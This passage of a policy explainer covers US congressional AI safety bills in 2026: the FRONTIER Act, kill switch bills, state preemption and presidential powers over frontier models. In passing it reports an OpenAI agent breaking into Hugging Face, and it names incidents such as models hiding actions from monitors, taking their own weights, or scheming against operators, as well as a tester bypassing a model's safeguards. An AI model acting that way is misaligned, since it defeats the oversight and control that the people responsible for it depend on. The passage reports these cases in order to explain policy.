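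Many AI bills were before Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on theirs. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a kill switch bill, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had the FRONTIER Act, the broadest of the bipartisan proposals. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a House committee to mark up the bill that month and add language on containing AI systems.

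On September 15 reporters asked the Senate's leaders what would happen next. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) records their answers:

- Thune, the majority leader, said he was still working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and thought it was the "right approach". But he wasn't sure "if it gets any traction".
- John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's deputy, didn't see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote". He pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities.
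- Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup. "The question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"
- Cantwell wasn't part of the talks, although she had given feedback earlier. She opposed a light-touch bill and told Republicans to "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants".

Cantwell, the top Democrat on the committee that would handle the bill, was not among the senators writing it. That was a poor way to get bipartisan agreement. Klobuchar could persuade some Democrats to support it, but Cantwell could have given the others a reason to vote no.

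Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch the same day, and several said afterward that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth. Trump had called the fears a hoax the day before, so a Republican who pushed for a bill would have been openly opposing the president seven weeks before an election. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress wrote any into law.

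Prospects were no better in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson thought heavy regulation would help China, and he signaled that the chamber wouldn't act on AI before a six-week recess.

The AI bills stalled in committee or in negotiations that month, so no senator had to vote against one, and voters couldn't look up who had opposed them. A recorded vote can help advocates even if the bill loses, because it shows which members they need to persuade. Leaders in both parties often avoid such votes because they reveal who opposed a bill.

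Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained the delay to the Associated Press by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Solender makes a similar point with three big bipartisan laws from 2021 and 2022, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, which Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. This pattern should worry anyone who fears superintelligence, since a loss of control might be permanent. Smaller accidents might be enough to make Congress act, though the Hugging Face break-in evidently didn't do so within two months.

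### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, in November 2023 with four other members of the Commerce Committee. It would have made companies report on how they managed AI that helped decide who got a job, a loan or housing. Companies using AI in areas such as critical infrastructure would have had to certify that their systems met federal standards. The sponsors promoted the bill as a light-touch alternative to stricter rules, and it wasn't about superintelligence.

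The Commerce Committee, which Cantwell then chaired, approved it on July 31, 2024. Schumer, then the majority leader, had said AI legislation was a priority, but the full Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

A bill that Cantwell herself had sponsored to establish the government's AI safety institute permanently in law also stalled. Her committee approved it the same day, and in October more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year. Congress didn't, even though the bill created no mandatory rules for companies. Committee approval and industry support aren't enough if congressional leaders don't set aside time for a bill.

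On September 10, 2026, people familiar with Thune's talks with Klobuchar and Cruz told Semafor that the three might introduce a bill within a week, and that it was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms. Five days later they still hadn't released the text. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, so his party's disagreement over whether to regulate and the president's opposition were probably bigger obstacles than finding time for the bill.

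The bill could do better in 2027. Thune and Cruz would be two of the four Republicans that Democrats need for cloture, and Trump might hesitate to veto a bill they helped write. But the committee that Cantwell is likely to chair could amend it first. If she makes it much stricter, though still far short of a ban, it could lose Thune and Cruz, and if she doesn't, it could lose Democrats who think it does too little.

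### Attaching a law to a must-pass bill

Sponsors who can't get floor time can try to attach their text to a bill that leaders already intend to pass. Members then have to accept the addition or vote against the whole package.

Congress forced the sale of TikTok this way in 2024. Many members feared that China's government could use the app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to spy on Americans or influence what they saw. Representatives introduced a bill on March 5 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and their calls flooded offices on March 7. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill that afternoon, 50 to 0. Some members said the calls had shown them how much power the app had. The full House passed the bill on March 13, 352 to 65.

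The bill then stalled in the Senate. Cantwell's committee was in no hurry to take it up, and she wanted to give ByteDance more time to find a buyer. In April House leaders extended the deadline from six months to as much as a year and put the bill into a $95 billion package that was mostly aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18 on April 23, and President Joe Biden signed it the next day, 50 days after the bill was introduced.

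The bill had several advantages that a superintelligence ban lacks. Leaders of both parties wanted it, intelligence officials had briefed members in secret, and its main target was a well-known foreign company. Cantwell's intervention also shows that a chair can bargain over a bill that bypasses her committee. She had leverage because House leaders needed the Senate to accept the package.

The TikTok law took effect on January 19, 2025, two days after the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Trump returned to office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He repeatedly extended the order, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well under way. His attorney general told Apple and Google that they wouldn't be punished for carrying the app. A group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business in January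 2026, a year after the deadline.

A president who disliked a law against superintelligence could also decline to enforce it. The year without enforcement of the TikTok law did little visible harm because the app stayed much the same, but a similar delay could matter far more if companies were close to building a superintelligence. The sponsors of a ban could let states or private citizens sue to enforce it, so that it wouldn't depend entirely on the Justice Department.

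### AI in the defense bill

AI advocates most often try to attach their proposals to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's version had only passed the Armed Services Committee.

Several groups wanted the defense bill to address AI. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Such an exemption could matter for safety because rival companies that agree to slow down together might otherwise be breaking competition law. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress called for rules on how the Pentagon develops AI. Export controls came up too, as one subject of a November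 dispute between Democratic leaders and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate each released a new version of the National Defense Authorization Act on December 8, with differences still to settle. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a long section on military research in which only one heading mentions artificial intelligence. It covers a pilot program for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems, which is useful but wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

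The same text also includes a water projects bill, a forestry bill and a State Department bill. Forestry has no more to do with defense than superintelligence does, so a ban isn't kept out because of its subject. The senior members of the two armed services committees negotiate the final text, and they generally accept an unrelated bill only if the leaders and the committees that normally handle the subject agree. In practice, a must-pass bill helps proposals that have broad support but no floor time, and does little for one that the chair of the relevant committee opposes.

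For that reason, small measures suit the defense bill best. Congress could use it to pay for research on controlling AI, or to require the Pentagon to report when one of its AI systems ignores instructions. These measures could give later lawmakers better evidence, though they would not prevent superintelligence.

### Does Congress know enough about AI?

Congress once had its own office for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment. It opened in the early 1970s and published about 750 reports on subjects such as acid rain, missile defense and genetic testing. Republicans stopped funding it in 1995, after winning control of Congress. Its roughly 140 staff cost about $22 million a year, less than the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 primaries.

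The law that created the office was never repealed, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it. But the old office often took more than a year to finish a report, and by then a study of frontier AI would describe models that companies had already replaced. A new version would have to produce short assessments within weeks, and it might do more good by lending experts to committees that are drafting bills.

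Congressional staff don't have time to fill the gap. Junior aides in House offices can spend more than half their time on constituents' messages. Committee staff specialize more and do most of the detailed drafting, but House committees lost about a third of their staff in the cuts that closed the technology office.

Outside groups have partly made up for this by paying for AI specialists to work in Congress as fellows, who can read a technical paper and explain it to a senator the same day. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI catastrophe, was funding some of them, and critics said this gave the foundation's views too much influence. That concern is fair, but company lobbyists also give offices free expertise, and an office without its own specialist can't easily check what either side tells it.

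Some members of Congress have technical training. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, Lieu studied computer science, and Bill Foster of Illinois was a physicist. Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the three chairs of the new House caucus, started a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies.

Newsweek describes that caucus as the first in Congress to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. It can invite speakers, agree on a position and help sponsors find allies in the other party, but it can't issue subpoenas, vote to send a bill to the floor or hire its own staff with House money. Its members are good people for advocates to approach first, though joining doesn't commit them to support a particular law.

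In 2023, Schumer held a series of private forums to educate the Senate about AI, including the one on doomsday scenarios for which Hodan Omaar wrote her statement. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call his decision to do so much of the work in private "a consequential mistake". They run a group that campaigns for public accountability in AI policy, and they had complained to Schumer at the time. Privacy lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it also meant the public couldn't see what the companies told senators. The forums led to a list of recommendations in May 2024 instead of a major law.

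### A new committee

Several Democrats now want a committee devoted to AI. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan one to coordinate policy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested another in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. Hickenlooper is a moderate who cosponsored Thune's light-touch bill in 2023, so the idea of banning a precursor to superintelligence has spread beyond Sanders.

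In the House, Foster and Lieu are pushing for a select committee with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is about to become Speaker, was reportedly open to the idea. IAPP notes that Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI could resist it, since they would have to share jurisdiction over AI just as they gained the power to act on it.

Most select committees can investigate but can't send a bill to the floor. Such a committee could question the heads of AI companies under oath and publish what it learned, but the chairs of existing committees would still decide which bills moved. It would help advocates who think Congress doesn't understand the danger more than those who think Congress understands it but has too many places for a bill to get stuck.

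Slotkin's proposal might address both problems. She wants a committee of members from both chambers and both parties, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee had nine senators and nine representatives. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and no other committee had jurisdiction over atomic energy. Its members had access to nuclear secrets, and many served for years, so they came to know the field well.

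Concentrating so much power in one committee also caused problems. The committee grew close to the agency it oversaw, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused the committee of neglecting the risks, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI could grow just as close to AI companies, especially if it depended on them for technical advice. Strict term limits for members would reduce that danger, but the committee would lose some of the expertise that makes it attractive in the first place.

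Existing committee chairs in both chambers would have to give up jurisdiction for Slotkin's committee to have the same powers, and opponents could filibuster the proposal in the Senate. A House select committee needs only a majority vote in the House, so Democrats could create one in January without Republican votes.

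## Why do weaker bills and state preemption divide supporters of regulation?

Most of the AI safety bills in Congress would leave companies free to build superintelligence. Some people who want a ban still support such bills as a start. Supporters of a ban are much warier of bills that would preempt, or override, state law, because states have already passed AI safety laws and might pass stricter ones.

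### Testing at the Energy Department

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require anyone developing a model using more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department. The department would look for signs of loss of control, ways a foreign enemy could turn the model into a weapon, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. A company that refused to join couldn't release its model.

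However, the text published by the U.S. Senate doesn't set a pass mark. A company could cooperate fully, receive a formal report that its model was dangerous, and release the model the next day. The department also couldn't halt training or stop the company from using the model internally.

The definition of loss of control is also broad. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot that swore after its developer told it not to. Testers would have to separate the trivial cases from the serious ones themselves.

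The bill would mainly produce information. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing and monitoring of AI hardware it thought necessary. It would also have to offer options for dealing with superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, one of which, the bill mentions, is nationalization. If the bill became law in mid-2027, the recommendations would be due by mid-2028, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on them.

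Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) expects the program to grow. The bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but the *Review* argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already "a de facto regulatory scheme". That could reassure people who want stronger rules later and alarm those who want none.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

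- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
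- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need an evaluator licensed by the department to judge whether it was doing enough about catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This could happen if a model evades its developer's control, among other ways. The evaluator would ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This test is worrying for superintelligence because a company that expects its system to cure most diseases could use those benefits to justify a chance of extinction that almost nobody else would accept.

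The strongest part of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, its use inside the company, or its development if the Secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections. Later orders could last 90 days each, and the Secretary could keep renewing them. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately disobeyed could get ten years in prison.

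This is the only one of the four bills that would let officials halt development. But the Secretary would have to know about the danger first, and companies wouldn't have to tell the government before starting a training run. The danger would also have to be "imminent," which is a high standard for a model that looks safe today but might help build a dangerous one next year.

The department could raise the 10^26 threshold but couldn't lower it as algorithms improve. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 already fall below it, by Jared Kaplan's account, so the bill might miss some of the best models on the market.

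Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, still calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks. He likes its flexibility, because licensed evaluators could update their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards. The act is more demanding than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, at least for the biggest companies.

### Two kill switch bills

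Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to cut off users or shut a model down, and to report dangerous incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown through the department's cybersecurity agency. A company could appeal but would have to obey during the appeal, and ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

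A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes these orders as a way to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower, because the Secretary could act only after an incident had happened outside testing. Some of these incidents need not hurt anyone, such as a model hiding its actions from its monitors or getting access to its own weights without permission.

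The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. At the prices in the earlier training-run example, that would buy about 6 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the threshold in the other two bills. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model still in private testing would meet neither condition, so the bill might not have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, even though sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Secretary could widen the definitions, but sponsors who want to cover such cases should do so in the bill itself.

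On September 16, Senator Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown mechanism, by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Any one senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day without hearing from the people involved (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). He had a point about hearings, but Kennedy thought his fellow Republicans had "no appetite" for doing anything.

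| Bill | Who would enforce it | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Can't stop it | Can block release only if the company won't take part in testing | Can fine a company that didn't take part |
| Obernolte–Trahan (FRONTIER) | Commerce Department | Probably can't stop it | Can suspend development or internal use if the risk is imminent | Can suspend it if the risk is imminent |
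| Lieu–Moran | Homeland Security Department | Can't stop it | Probably can't stop it | Can order a shutdown after an incident |
| Kennedy | Unclear | Can't stop it | Unclear | Depends on who may use the switch |

A shutdown switch is useful only if someone is willing to use it in time. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that lawmakers haven't made clear who would decide, what they would shut off, or when they could justify it. Officials might have good reason to hesitate if a hospital or power company relied on the same model. Turning off the developer's servers also won't stop any copies of the model elsewhere.

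The bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, even the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders. If Congress passed that bill and the Lieu–Moran bill without reconciling them, a company could argue that Homeland Security's shutdown order was invalid.

### What the companies want

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Companies would publish safety frameworks and pay for yearly audits, and they could still be liable for severe harm. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

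Khan (2026) reviewed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The testing center couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. A company could therefore avoid a serious test because the government hadn't hired enough people. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress at improving itself, and the plan leaves the testing center to work this out with the companies it is testing. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier companies, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to wait for a private industry of evaluators to appear.

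Anthropic proposed stricter rules eight days later. Models would go through a testing system based on aviation's, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was much weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't have needed a license. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

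Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to stop first and could argue in court later, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first. A judge can act within a day in an emergency, but only if officials have their evidence ready, and even a day may be too long if a model is escaping from its developer. But an official who can halt a company without going to court can also abuse that power, for instance to punish a company the president dislikes.

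### The fight over state laws

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state can require employers to pay more. AI companies want a ceiling, at least on safety rules for developers, because they train one model for the whole country and don't want 50 sets of rules for it.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without creating federal safety rules in exchange. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for broadband money so that it could pass under the budget procedure. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with some exceptions, then withdrew her support a day later.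 Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

This vote, which opponents of preemption often cite, makes them look stronger than they were. Once the compromise collapsed, senators who had been willing to support it had little reason to cast a losing vote, and even Cruz voted to remove the preemption provision.

House leaders tried to put preemption into the defense bill that fall but gave up in early December. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump still needed Congress to pass preemption.

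The White House again called for preemption in March 2026 as part of a national policy framework. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and several colleagues responded with a bill to repeal the December order, as Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* reports.

Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own preemption plan the same month. It would replace state rules with federal ones, including a duty of care for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The plan was consistent with her earlier criticism of Cruz and others for wanting to limit state laws without a federal law to replace them. She argued in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* that a single set of rules could protect children, artists and communities near data centers.

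In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from which the FRONTIER Act later developed. It would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), states could still have regulated how people use AI after its release, including companion chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) had already proposed trading some transparency for a three-year national "learning period" without state rules.

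Trahan got a lot of criticism from the left for the draft bill's state preemption. One statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry". The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

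The FRONTIER Act, which came seven weeks after the June draft, would override fewer state laws, but its preemption, unlike the draft's, has no expiry date. It would stop states from requiring developers to disclose their catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In September, Roll Call was still describing the preemption as lasting three years, so advocates should check which version a staffer has in mind.

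By early December, Congress had passed no law overriding the states. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### What would the states lose?

The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act targets safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't let the state block a model. The FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties and add licensed evaluators and emergency orders. As written, it is stronger than the California law it would replace.

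States would mostly lose the chance to go further than the bill does. California couldn't require better audits if the federal ones proved useless, and it probably couldn't require developers to get a license. A state ban on building superintelligence might survive, since a ban isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, but a company would certainly challenge it. The bill blocks only "new substantive obligations", and lawyers could argue for years about whether that includes laws already in force.

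The bill would also leave a gap, because preemption would take effect as soon as it became law, while companies would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Khan warned in June that OpenAI's plan could similarly remove state laws before the federal system was working. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state law in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.

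Enforcement is harder to fix. State attorneys general could sue companies for breaking some of the federal rules, but a state's case would stop if the Justice Department filed its own over the same violations. An administration that opposed the law could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. And if the Commerce Secretary declined to issue an emergency order, state officials couldn't issue one themselves.

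The companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable in principle, because 50 different state incident forms would make nobody safer. It is less convincing today, because OpenAI itself says in its plan that the California, New York and Illinois laws share common requirements, and cites this as evidence that Congress could adopt those requirements nationally. A company that can follow one of these laws can probably follow all three without much trouble.

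Preemption is also the best thing advocates have to trade. Companies badly want it, and Congress can give it to them only once. Advocates who accept a weak law in exchange may have nothing comparable to offer for a strong one later. Senator Cantwell's position allows for a trade, since she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Even people who agree with her could disagree about how strong the standard must be, and someone who thinks only a ban will prevent extinction may not accept anything less.

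### Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of gradual steps say Congress has to start with something it can pass. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, called the bill "only the first step" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A modest law could pay for experts, give officials access to models and produce test results that frighten members who ignored the briefings. Giving an existing agency more power is also easier than creating a new one.

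Drug regulation is a good example. The 1906 federal drug law mainly punished false labels, and didn't require drug makers to show their products were safe. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. But the agency already had more than 200 inspectors and chemists, who tracked down most of what was left. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

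It took 32 years and a disaster caused by a poisonous medicine for the country to write a better law. The country could recover from that disaster, but it might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

People who want a ban worry that a modest law would let members of Congress say they had dealt with AI. The companies would carry on as before, and reporters and voters would turn to other issues. Public concern is high now, and a law about safety paperwork could waste it. Frazier cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

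Tobacco is probably the best example for supporters of regulation who oppose weaker bills and preemption. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packs and stopped states from requiring stronger ones on packs. For a few years, the law also kept regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements. Cigarette companies later used the federal warnings to defend themselves in court against smokers who said the companies hadn't told them enough. The Food and Drug Administration didn't get clear authority over tobacco until 2009. Some pressure on Congress continued, though, and within five years of the 1965 law it banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

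Offering a small measure may also reduce support for a big one. In experiments reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people became less willing to support the tax when they could also choose a mild policy that automatically enrolled households in green energy. The effect shrank when the researchers told people how little the mild policy would achieve. If AI is similar, advocates can support a modest bill more safely by emphasizing that it isn't enough, as Subramanyam did. But the comparison may not hold, because a carbon tax costs voters money in an obvious way and a ban on superintelligence might not.

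Advocates could run a similar experiment on AI. They could tell half of a group of voters that Congress had passed a testing law, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether they support a ban. Much lower support in the first half would strengthen the case for holding out. Advocates could also watch how Congress acts after passing a modest law. The gradual approach would look much better if the law's sponsors came back with a stronger bill and the agency's test results persuaded more members to support it, and worse if companies and party leaders cited the law as a reason to wait.

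The states offer some early evidence for taking gradual steps. California's governor vetoed a stronger safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. By June 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to adopt similar national rules. These modest laws have spread, but all three are mainly about transparency, so they don't show that modest laws lead to stronger ones.

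If the FRONTIER Act became law in July 2027, the first federal safety frameworks would be due in July 2028. If AI takes over AI research in 2033, at the late end of the forecasts, Congress could pass a second, stronger law before then, but it would have very little time to do so if that happens in 2028.

Both sides can sometimes support the same bill. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that ControlAI, which wants a ban, supports the Lieu–Moran bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a more moderate group, also endorsed it as a "commonsense safeguard", according to MacKenzie in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill has no clause overriding state safety laws, so a ban supporter who backs it gives up much less than one who backs the FRONTIER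 Act.

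## What can the president do alone, and what could courts strike down?

Congress may take years to pass any of these bills, or never pass one. In the meantime, the president can keep a frontier model off the market for a few weeks, as the government did in June 2026. Existing law probably doesn't let a president stop an American company from training a superintelligence in an American data center. Congress could give the president that power, and most of a carefully drafted law would probably survive in court.

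A president can't simply order a private company to stop work. In 1952, Harry Truman tried to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he couldn't, because Congress hadn't given him that power. An order against an AI company would therefore need authority from a statute, most likely one of four kinds.

| Authority | What it lets the president do | Could it stop a domestic training run? |
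|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a license to send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals | Not directly |
| Defense Production Act | Put defense orders first, allocate goods and services, demand information | Possibly, but no court has approved this |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings that involve a foreign country or its citizens | Almost certainly not |
| Federal contracts | Set conditions on what the government buys | Only if the company would rather stop than lose the business |

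### Export controls

The Commerce Department first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model on June 12, 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

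The department can act this quickly because an "is informed" letter to a single company imposes a license requirement immediately and without public notice. Another rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's home country.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards, making the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw it. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

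Legal scholars disagree about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the authority plausible, at least for a model's weights. But ordinary users send questions and get answers without ever receiving the weights, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as releasing the technology. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. One customer sued on June 23. The government lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a think tank, so the episode is weak evidence of what a court would allow.

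Even a lawful order of this kind wouldn't apply to a training run in Texas if the weights stayed there and the staff were all citizens or permanent residents. Frontier companies employ many foreign researchers, though, and an order covering the weights could force them off a project. That would slow the project but might also remove some of the people who know how to make the model safer.

### The Defense Production Act

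The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely way for a president to stop a training run, though still a doubtful one. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. A president could try to reserve so many AI chips for defense work that a company couldn't finish its run.

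No one knows whether a court would accept this. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The statute also lets the president ration civilian goods only if they are scarce materials essential to defense. A president whose real aim was to prevent superintelligence might struggle to show that the Pentagon needed all those chips.

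In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act for almost the opposite purpose, to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable argument for changing the terms on which Anthropic sold an existing model, and a weaker one for making the company retrain it.

In 2023, President Joe Biden also used the act to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the act lets the government demand the model itself for testing. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them. During an earlier lapse, in the fall of 2025, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained at the time.

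The section of the act that may be most useful to advocates lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists that section among the few that don't expire. A president who agreed with the company heads who called in September for a slowdown could find that AI threatened national defense, approve a joint slowdown and give the participating companies some protection from antitrust suits, but any company could refuse to join.

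### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions involving foreigners. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions. It might keep a foreign investor's money out of an AI project, but it would have little effect on an American company using its own money and chips at home. The act also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a model and its answers arguably qualify, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay.

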